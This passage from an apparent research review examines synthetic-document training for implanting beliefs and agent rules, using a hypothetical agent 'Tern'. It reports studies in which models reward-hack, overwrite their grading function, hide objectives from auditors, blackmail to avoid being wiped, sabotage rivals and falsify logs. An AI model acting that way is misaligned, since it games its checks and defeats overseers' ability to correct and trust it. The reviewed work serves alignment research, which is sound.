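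SDF can help in a similar way, because the model writing the synthetic documents can spell out the rule's consequences. For Tern, some documents should start from the situation ("The disk was full, so Tern...") and others from the agent. A corpus that always starts with Tern's name and ends with the rule would teach the association in only that direction.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

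A model could learn to repeat a claim without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised tests for this and used them to compare SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible recent news to an inverse cube law of gravity.

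The tests covered three properties:

- **Generality.** The model had to use the claim in a task that did not mention it. If it believed that cakes bake at 450°F, would it write that temperature into code for a smart oven, or allow for more wear on the ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.
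- **Internal representation.** The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. They then checked how it classified the implanted claim.

Prompting and SDF both passed the tests of generality, except on the most absurd claims, and AlphaEdit failed them. Only SDF also held up when models were challenged. Models that had the claim in their prompt often gave it up, whereas models trained on documents usually defended it and cited supporting details from the documents. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. On the internal test, the probe classified most claims implanted by prompting or SDF as true, again except for the most absurd.

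Slocum and colleagues used a stricter probe and got a less favourable result. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and looked for any linear pattern that separated true from false. The pattern they found identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was, so identifying a claim as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it.

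SDF implanted false claims better when the original model found them plausible. On most of the tests, the probability that the original model assigned to a claim explained about 60% of the variation in how well it was implanted. That is fairly encouraging for agent rules, because "Tern asks before deleting" contradicts nothing a model has learned about the world. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims, and they list normative beliefs and larger systems of belief as untested. A model could be certain that Tern asks before deleting and still attach no importance to asking.

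Their experiments also help explain why the pipelines generate so many kinds of document. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more varied prompts to generate them made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved performance when the model had to apply the claim to something only indirectly related. Wang and colleagues got good results from paraphrases alone, but they were testing belief. Variety is probably worth the extra effort for an agent that has to act on a rule.

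The number of documents mattered less for plausible claims. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and several passes over a smaller set worked well. For an absurd claim about computer code, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%, even with the same amount of training.

### Documents that a model might not trust

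Models can learn to give some sources more weight than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions that gave famous people nonsense names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data also included questions and answers about those names. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

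The researchers then trained Pythia on new definitions without any questions. Although all of these were correct, Pythia made better use of the ones that began with the reliable string. The difference was small, but greater in larger models. When asked directly who a name stood for, Pythia did best on definitions that began with a string it had never seen before, a result that remains unexplained. Definitions worked very badly when the person came before the nonsense name, as the reversal curse would predict.

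If models discount unreliable text, training on synthetic documents could backfire. A capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated, since they are machine-written and no other text refers to the events in them, and give them little weight. Worse, it might work out what the documents were for and conclude that its developer tried to deceive it. Fiction is full of characters who rebel after discovering that their world was an illusion, and the model might imitate them. A developer could easily miss the problem, because weaker models would show no sign of it.

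The results of Slocum and colleagues count against the milder version of this worry. They rewrote their documents to cite real and respected institutions, invented ones, or none, and this made no difference to what the model believed. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and direct. SDF also worked better in larger models, and it still worked when models knew about it.

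None of this tests whether a model would come to distrust its developer, and there is no direct evidence that one would. But the stricter probe shows that models can represent implanted claims differently from ordinary knowledge, so a future model might notice the difference. The simplest precaution is to tell the model that the documents are synthetic and explain why they exist. Explaining this should be easier for a rule than for a false claim about cakes, because a statement about how Tern behaves becomes true if the training works.

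### Rules that forbid something

Many rules in a specification are prohibitions, which may be harder to teach through documents. A sentence like "Tern never deletes files without asking" mentions Tern and deleting files together. If training works largely by linking things that occur together, it could strengthen that link and fail to teach the "never".

Baines and colleagues cite *Negation neglect* (Mayne and others, 2026) for the finding that models can learn the content of documents imperfectly when the documents contain negations. Older models had trouble with negation too. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues found in *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) that additional training on negated sentences cut the error rate of BERT, an early language model, to 4% on a test of negated facts, so the weakness was at least partly correctable.

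Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to describe what the agent does in place of the forbidden act. "Tern lists the files and waits for an answer" contains no negation and specifies the action. Some prohibitions are hard to rewrite this way because they forbid one act and leave countless acceptable alternatives.

Training by example avoids negated sentences, but it can teach something cruder than the rule. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and never stated the rule to either. One version learned from 900 recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for leaving out more of the five ingredients.

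| | Untrained | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one of the five when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Both versions followed the rule on most new dishes but became worse at saying which ingredients they avoided. This may be because the models had largely stopped mentioning the ingredients at all, even when asked about someone else's cooking (last row). Adding 20 examples of the model listing its banned ingredients did not help and lowered compliance to 78%.

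The untrained model had no rule to report, so the fall from 0.48 is not quite a loss of self-knowledge. The trained models could also still predict their own behaviour to some extent. When Agarwal asked what ingredients the model would use, its answers predicted the contents of its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, against 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. The experiment involved one small model and one kind of task, but it is a reason not to judge a model's training by asking it to list its rules. Baines and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in the models they trained, which could recite a charter while breaking it.

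## Documents describing AIs that behave badly or well

Most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes what AIs do and contains no rules. If such descriptions affect behaviour, then web complaints about coding agents that deleted files without asking would weaken the effect of documents in which Tern asks first. Several groups have tested whether they do by writing many documents in which AIs behave badly or well and comparing models trained on them.

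### Two opposite accounts of Claude

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that any program passes it. Hu and colleagues wrote two opposed corpora about it. One describes a Claude that always hacks and Anthropic training tasks that are easy to exploit, while the other describes a Claude that never hacks and tasks that are completely secure. The always-hacks corpus was larger (150 million tokens against 92 million) because the researchers added claims that tied the pursuit of reward to hacking. The extra text probably mattered little, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

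The researchers trained base models of several sizes on three passes through one corpus or the other. They then gave the models tasks that slightly invited cheating. For instance, a model asked to write a persuasive review of a phone could exaggerate the phone's features and leave out its faults. All the examples in the prompt showed honest work, and the instructions stated that the model's scratchpad was hidden from oversight.

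| | No documents | Always-hacks documents | Never-hacks documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model: tasks hacked | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model: reasoned about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: tasks hacked | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoned about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Training moved the models' behaviour towards what the documents described, but not nearly all the way. After training on documents in which Claude hacks at every opportunity, the largest model went from hacking on about one task in twenty to one in eleven. The same documents did not increase hacking in another model, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and documents in which Claude never hacks did not reduce it in a small model that had trouble staying on task at all. The scores are also rough, because a classifier had to judge things like whether a piece of writing was pretentious,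 and an honest answer could easily fail.

The models' scratchpad reasoning changed more than their behaviour. Even the never-hacks documents made the largest model reason more about reward. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a claim in those documents that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The corpora therefore taught the models which behaviour earns reward as well as what Claude is like. A model might hack less because it has learned that Claude is honest, or because it has learned that hacking doesn't work, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

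The effects extended to other kinds of tasks. After a short round of RL that rewarded only the format of the answers, the version of Haiku trained on always-hacks documents deceived more often and was more likely to match its political answers to the user's stated views. It also tried to overwrite the function that graded its code in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Haiku without documents tried in 0.02% of cases, and none of the other versions ever succeeded.

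More realistic training removed the worst of these effects. Hu and colleagues tried supervised training on conversations and, separately, RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both nearly or completely eliminated the overwriting. The extra deception disappeared too, except that one form of RL left deceptive reasoning at 1.5%, up from 0.1%. Smaller differences in hacking and flattery often remained after RL, but less often after supervised training. The researchers think this is because supervised training imposes text from outside, whereas RL uses the model's own attempts. A company would normally use both in sequence, which would probably remove more of these differences.

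However, low rates at that stage can be misleading. In a further test, supervised training reduced reasoning about reward to very low levels in every version. When the researchers then rewarded hacking directly, the version previously trained on always-hacks documents took up such reasoning much more than the others.

### Documents about what earns reward

In another 2025 experiment, Marks and others gave a model false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and asked four teams of people to discover its hidden objective. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* repeats the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Later training taught the model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so.

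A document of this kind describes the grader without specifying how the model should respond to it. The replication's researchers tested the model on situations unlike its training and concluded that it had adopted a general objective of pleasing reward models. If so, the model did much more than copy the demonstrated cases. The most direct evidence would come from its behavior on biases that the documents described but the later training never demonstrated.

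One such bias was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method for finding what fine-tuning has changed in a model by comparing next-token scores before and after. When the researchers applied it to the replicated model using Spanish or multilingual text, colour words were among the tokens that stood out. The model had evidently connected Spanish with colours, but not necessarily to please a reward model, because documents that keep mentioning the two together could create the same connection by association. The method also picked up words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, even though training had included a stage meant to hide them.

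### Good and bad AIs from the start of training

Both of those experiments added documents after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from the start of pretraining on text that differed only in its content about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, a keyword filter replaced the 8% to 9% of documents that discussed AI or portrayed robots and similar beings as a threat. The last two trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

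The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI that is designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles and podcasts, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar position chose the bad action and about 2,800 in which it chose the good one. The documents included research papers, news stories and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. No documents were written for the 1,503 textbook scenarios.

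The next table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action. It includes two more models that were trained on the synthetic documents only at the very end of base training, in an extra billion tokens of which the documents made up half. "After post-training" means after training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with the instruction "You are an AI assistant".

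| Training text | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios | After post-training, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad AIs throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad AIs at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Good AIs throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
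| Good AIs at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Adding documents that describe AIs behaving well worked far better than removing text about AI. This helps developers, because filtering is laborious and may remove useful material. Adding the documents at the end of training also worked, with a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so developers don't need to retrain a model from scratch. Average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

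Documents about badly behaved AIs barely raised the base model's score when they were spread through the whole of training. Surprisingly, after post-training that model behaved better than one trained without them. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. When the same documents came at the end of training, they raised the score sharply, and part of the increase remained after post-training. Each kind of training was run only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

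Post-training made the good-AI models slightly worse, probably because its safety examples were about harmful requests from users, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Training on another 730 million tokens of quiz questions and Python programming after that changed every model little.

The scenarios are close to an ideal test for the documents, because they share subjects and many details with the training text and require only a single-letter answer. The textbook scenarios are a fairer test, but they involve the same sorts of temptation in the same format. Text about good AIs helped much less when it was less similar to the scenarios. A model trained on 881 million tokens of classic fiction with admirable AIs written in, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, did far worse than one trained on the scenario documents. The researchers suggest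 that too much of the stories is plot and scenery, or that a model this small cannot apply lessons from such different settings to an AI's situation. Kutasov and colleagues later had more success with stories in Claude models.

Another set of stories featured a virtuous entity with an invented name. A model trained on these stories did better than the unfiltered model when its prompt told it that it was that entity. But it had also trained on filtered text, and the table shows that filtering improves the score without any stories. The result is therefore not clear evidence for the self-knowledge account, in which a model acts on facts about the character it takes itself to be.

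### The same documents in a larger model

Models with 6.9 billion parameters cannot do much as agents, so the scenarios could only measure which action a model would pick from a list. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing the documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models.

OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the good-AI documents, about 340 million tokens, and another copy on the same quantity of bad-AI documents. A third copy was trained on neither. A typical good-AI document is a film outline in which an AI monitor called Astra reviews another AI's code and chooses honesty over deception. One of the bad-AI documents is a news feature about a monitor that finds a security flaw and doesn't report it. OpenAI then trained all three copies with supervised fine-tuning and RL on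 mathematics, programming and question answering. It left out safety training to avoid obscuring the effect of the documents. In every test, the models could reason before answering.

| Tests | Good-AI documents compared with bad-AI documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining* | Good-AI model clearly better | Good-AI model better, bad-AI model worse |
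| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, with one exception each way | Both models as good or better on all seven |
| Agent tests | Results vary, with no significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but all of them behaved much better than the small models had, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook scenarios.

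The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, and a version of the blackmail scenario. The two sets of documents had similar effects on these tests. The good-AI model did better on blackmail, perhaps because the documents often discuss threats of replacement, and the bad-AI model did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs about human well-being. Both models did substantially better on those two tests than the model without documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during RL, and OpenAI concluded that additional RL mattered more than the choice of documents.

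The agent tests checked whether the models would secretly break rules or cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution. The good-AI model did best on the tests for collusion with other agents and falsified logs, and worst on a test that involved verifying long documents. These results give little reason to expect that training Tern on stories of careful agents would make it careful.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test may have used too few documents or the wrong kind, and that the effect might last longer if the documents came earlier in training. It also notes that a finished product would have had safety training, which could strengthen or eliminate the effect.

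OpenAI wrote in its summary that the harm from the bad-AI documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. One of the researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* gave a more hopeful reading, replying that differences on the multiple-choice scenarios had lasted through heavy RL and that the good-AI model had improved on some of the agent tests closest to its documents. The researcher added that the dataset had taken about three days to make, for a narrow experimental question, and that a better one might do much more, but conceded that the results were some evidence that it is hard to change how agents behave by training on descriptive documents. Geodesic Research, the group's organisation, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through a company's full post-training. It now studies documents together with the training that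 follows them.

### Whether the documents only make alignment salient

OpenAI had no good explanation for why documents about treacherous AIs would make a model behave better, but suggested that they make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour from RL more quickly. The reply went further and attributed most of the effect to salience. On this view, the documents familiarise a model with behaviours such as deception and sabotage as things to notice, and it matters little whether the AIs in them give way to temptation. A developer's description of a trustworthy AI would then help no more than stories about treacherous ones.

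In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, the bad-AI model ended up better than its unfiltered counterpart, which fits this view. OpenAI's result is harder to explain by salience, because the RL in that test rewarded correct mathematics and working code and included no training in good behaviour. OpenAI did observe better behaviour as RL went on, but nobody has shown what caused the improvement.

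There are more mundane explanations for this result. The model trained without the documents had 340 million fewer tokens of training, and OpenAI did not train a copy on the same amount of text about something else, so any extra midtraining might have helped. The documents might also have taught the models to recognise alignment tests, a possibility that OpenAI raises itself. After training on hundreds of millions of tokens about AIs facing temptation, a model would almost certainly have seen situations like the blackmail scenario.

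Salience cannot explain everything, either. Hu and colleagues' two corpora used the language of reward hacking about equally often, yet one raised the rate of hacking and the other lowered it. The base models in *Alignment Pretraining* also moved in opposite directions, as did OpenAI's models on the scenarios nearest to the documents. Making a subject salient can also do harm. *Shallow Beliefs* trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the model then misbehaved more in a variant of the blackmail scenario, before any RL.

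The most plausible reading is that a model learns whether the AIs in its documents behave badly or well, and that this strongly affects its answers to questions resembling the documents. The effect weakens as questions become less like the documents and as the model is trained further, until only the effects common to both kinds of document remain. Those could come from salience, test recognition or extra training, and OpenAI's experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

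### Bad behaviour confined to a special mode

A later experiment came closer to separating the effect of the documents' subject from the effect of training on documents at all. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents in which AIs misbehave only in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented token. In a typical document, an assistant in this mode plays down the symptoms of a heart attack, and a researcher's note then explains that outside the mode it would have told the user to call an ambulance.

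The researchers wanted to protect a model from bad examples in its later training. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and taught it to hold conversations. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. When they tested it without the special token, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the same fine-tuning examples, such as answering in German, still carried over.

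To test how much the documents' subject mattered, O'Brien and colleagues wrote three more sets. In one, quarantine mode made the AI relate every question to baking, and in another to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the third, the mode changed nothing and the AI behaved well throughout. These documents also reduced misalignment, by an average of 9 percentage points on the advice questions and 13 on the broader tests. Documents about an AI that relates everything to baking do not make alignment salient, so part of the benefit must have another source. The researchers think that a model may learn to tie whatever it is taught in a marked context to that context, or that the documents may make this kind of separation salient.

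The documents' subject mattered more when the researchers replaced the fine-tuning examples with RL that rewarded dangerous advice. Under RL, the three harmless sets did not reliably protect the model, and only the documents that combined risky advice, rogue AIs and AIs that help malicious users worked in every run.

The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the special token, also raised harmful advice from 21% to 51%. A simpler method, which puts an instruction to give harmful advice in the system prompt during the bad fine-tuning, did better on the advice questions and about equally well on the broader tests.

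More documents did not always help. In a separate series of runs, 10 million tokens had little effect, 300 million gave the lowest rate of harmful advice (26%), and at 1.8 billion the rate rose again to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the model learned the bad behaviour without the condition attached to it, much as models can miss the "never" in a prohibition. If they are right, illustrating a rule with many accounts of agents breaking it is risky, even if every account condemns the agent.

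### Documents that credit a model with good traits

The AIs in the *Alignment Pretraining* documents are mostly invented characters, and the documents don't identify the model being trained as one of them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a more direct approach. The researchers wrote Reddit threads, blog posts, e-mails and papers about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on these documents. They then fine-tuned the model on conversations in which it displayed the traits.

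The experiment used four safety tests that differed from the training conversations. In one, the model played a therapist to a client with delusions. In another, an automated auditor spent five turns trying to get the model to violate a particular trait. The other two gave the model tools, and one of these was based on the agentic misalignment scenarios. The demonstrations improved results on all four tests. The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the demonstrations. The results for agents were better than in OpenAI's experiment. Naming the model in the documents may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

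Training on the documents eventually succeeded, but for weeks it brought no benefit and often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Documents were much better than demonstrations at teaching the model to state its traits.

Google DeepMind did not run controlled comparisons to find out what made the difference, but its researchers think several choices may have helped. They started from a base model so that the documents could not overwrite skills learned in conversation training. Before writing each document, they decided which trait it would show, what Gemini would do, and how the document would reveal Gemini's reason, for instance by having someone quote its explanation. A model then criticised each draft and, ideally, rewrote it from scratch. The best results came from a description of Gemini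 that also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them.

The researchers also searched the documents for plots that recurred too often. In one common plot, a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that it was right, which the researchers think gave the model a confused signal. The thread in which one administrator complains about Tern and another defends it is similar. One such thread is harmless, but a pipeline that generates tens of thousands of documents could easily repeat the same quarrel in most of them.

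A model can also learn a behaviour without learning when it applies. If nearly every document presents a situation that calls for a trait, the model can predict the text just as well by assuming that the trait always applies. When the researchers used demonstrations to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, it began to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Tern's documents should therefore include plenty of ordinary work in which no file is at risk and Tern simply does the task.

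## Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution

Two months after OpenAI reported its mostly negative results, Anthropic published more encouraging ones in *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on text about Claude's constitution, and the models then used blackmail much less often in the agentic misalignment test. The researchers also tried several other kinds of training data, and the most efficient was a small set of conversations.

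### Why the Claude 4 models misbehaved

Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for such failures in the Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded this behaviour by accident, or training in other skills might have generalised badly. Safety training might also have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

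Kutasov and colleagues settled on the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not cover an agent that reads in a company's e-mail that it is about to be wiped. They think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in that story would do. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

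Two other experiments support this diagnosis. In the first, Kutasov and colleagues put a smaller model through a reduced version of Anthropic's safety training, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. In the second, they took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools. The request stayed the same and the tools were of no use for it, but mixing in these altered tasks made misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios fall a little faster. Because the system prompts also changed, the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

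The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour kept falling during later RL, which would be odd if RL were the cause. But that RL used harmlessness tasks, so it cannot show whether training in mathematics or programming had made behaviour worse. Text about well-behaved AIs might reduce blackmail whatever the cause, so its success does not prove what the cause was.

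### Documents, stories and advice

If the models were reverting to behavior learned in pretraining, training them on more pretraining-style text might change that behavior. Kutasov and colleagues generated fictional stories and documents about the constitution for this purpose. They also generated conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas, and used these demonstrations, which include reasons, for supervised fine-tuning.

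Claude generated the constitution documents in much the same way as in other SDF pipelines, but its prompt contained the whole constitution instead of a list of key facts. A final step scored the documents and removed those that did not fit the constitution.

The instructions forbid invented facts about the outside world, because the model might learn them as true. Documents may criticise the constitution but may not show Claude violating it, in case the model learns that this is how it behaves. The documents discuss Claude from the outside, but they can quote it or include sample conversations, so the corpus contains some demonstrations as well as descriptions.

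The stories also demonstrate behaviour, and their narration can give a character's reasons. For the first set, the researchers gave a base model the constitution, followed by text introducing a story supposedly by Claude about a superintelligent AI, and let the model continue. A later set of about 12,000 stories portrays AIs with good "mental health" who set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes how they experience this. Neither set was specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

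### Results for documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on the documents or stories and then on a small, general set of conversations, so that the models could act as assistants. The comparison models were trained only on the conversations. All the base models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the agentic misalignment test, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

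The first set of stories had only 14 million tokens but reduced misbehaviour significantly. A mixture of constitution documents and some stories, totalling more than 300 million tokens, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large mixture that emphasised stories gave the best result, cutting the rate from 65% to 19%. Rates kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens, and Kutasov and colleagues expect larger corpora to reduce them further.

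The style of the documents also mattered. The researchers tried documents about Claude, documents about AIs in general, and documents claiming that an AI that follows the constitution in one respect follows it in others. The last kind was meant to create the sort of link between behaviours that Hahm and colleagues studied. But the most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think free discussion lets a model explore the details in a way that a list of orders would not.

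Adding the mental-health stories, about 30 million tokens, to the earlier datasets reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The reason is unclear. The researchers suspect that the psychological content helped, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well. The mixture with these stories also seems to have contained more text overall, which tends to lower the blackmail rate on its own.

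The main result has a similar weakness, since the comparison models got no extra training text. What the constitution says about ethics and AI very probably caused some of the improvement, but it is unknown how much because there was no control like the invented handbook in *Constitutional adapters*.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues had first tried a more obvious remedy, training on scenarios very like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation, but this worked surprisingly badly.

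The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, and removed the instructions before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The resulting transcripts contained more discussion of ethics. In one, an AI has the chance to falsify performance data before an unfair comparison with a rival. It considers its obligations, then decides to finish its urgent work, document the situation and object through the proper channels. Training on transcripts like this one reduced misbehaviour far more.

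| Conversations used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour in three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They may be right, but the experiment did not keep the actions constant. The extra instructions also told the model to be transparent, speak up against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. Claude could therefore have learned better alternatives to sabotage from the new transcripts, as well as better reasons for avoiding it.

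The advice conversations are less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. In one, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold and suggests allowing faster responses only where the effects are easy to reverse. It also asks whether the approval process could be quicker. A developer could write similar conversations for Tern, in which users ask whether their own clean-up scripts should delete files without confirmation.

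Most of the benefit came from showing Claude the relevant section of the constitution after it had drafted a reply for these conversations, and having it rewrite the reply to fit better. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2%. Discussing dilemmas therefore achieved little by itself, and the constitution influenced the model through the quality of the replies.

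The model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on temptations on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which an AI looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. In the blackmail scenario, a model trained on advice listed five options, including telling Kyle's superiors about the affair, and concluded that it should let the wipe go ahead because the company's leaders had the right to approve it.

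These results are hard to compare precisely with those for documents, which came from models with much higher initial rates of misbehaviour and often measured only blackmail. Still, documents look like an inefficient way to fix this particular problem, since 3 million tokens of advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour in Sonnet 4, while a hundred times as many tokens of documents and stories left the blackmail rate at 25%.

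### The same content as documents and as chat

Kutasov and colleagues also tested how much the format matters when the content stays the same. They had Claude turn each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant answers with a lightly reworded version of the document. They then trained separate models on the documents and the conversations, and asked the models about the constitution.

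Models trained on documents were better at recalling the constitution and avoiding false claims about it. This was true for every style of document, including descriptions of what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and of how Claude tends to behave. These models did only slightly better on open-ended questions, which test behaviour more than knowledge.

The researchers suggest that this happens because a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, and learns from conversations mainly how to use those facts. Training on a conversation about the constitution could teach the model that the answer is true, but because the model has never seen the information before, it could also teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values. This explanation is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the result.

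Anthropic presents this result as agreeing with an earlier finding by Slocum and colleagues, but that finding is more mixed. They implanted false claims, such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F, through conversations as well as documents. The conversations worked less well than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, as it usually does in supervised fine-tuning, but equally well when it also covered the users' messages. If Anthropic's comparison used the usual loss, this could explain some of the difference between documents and conversations.

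The comparison also measured only how the models answered questions about the constitution and its values. It did not test whether documents prevent blackmail better than conversations with the same content.

### Teaching compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, made a similar comparison for concern about animal welfare, which ordinary safety training hardly covers. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question–answer pairs. The documents, which included memos, research abstracts and news articles, treated animal welfare as part of good decision-making and claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AIs naturally develop empathy for animals. In a typical question–answer pair, a user asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer brutal treatment, and the assistant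 replies that they can be.

The test had 26 questions, such as how a city could move a colony of foxes out of a park. Another language model graded the answers on criteria like whether they considered the animals' interests. Brazilek and Tidmarsh repeated the test after further training on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples in later training | Score after documents | Score after question–answer pairs |
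|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The comparison in the first row was very uneven, so the documents' win is less decisive than it looks. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of training and the question–answer pairs only 0.19 million, partly because the replies were short and the loss was computed only on them. The content also differed between the two formats, whereas Anthropic had converted the same documents into chat. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ruled out one other explanation, that leading questions had weakened the question–answer training. When they made the questions neutral, documents still did better by 7 percentage points.

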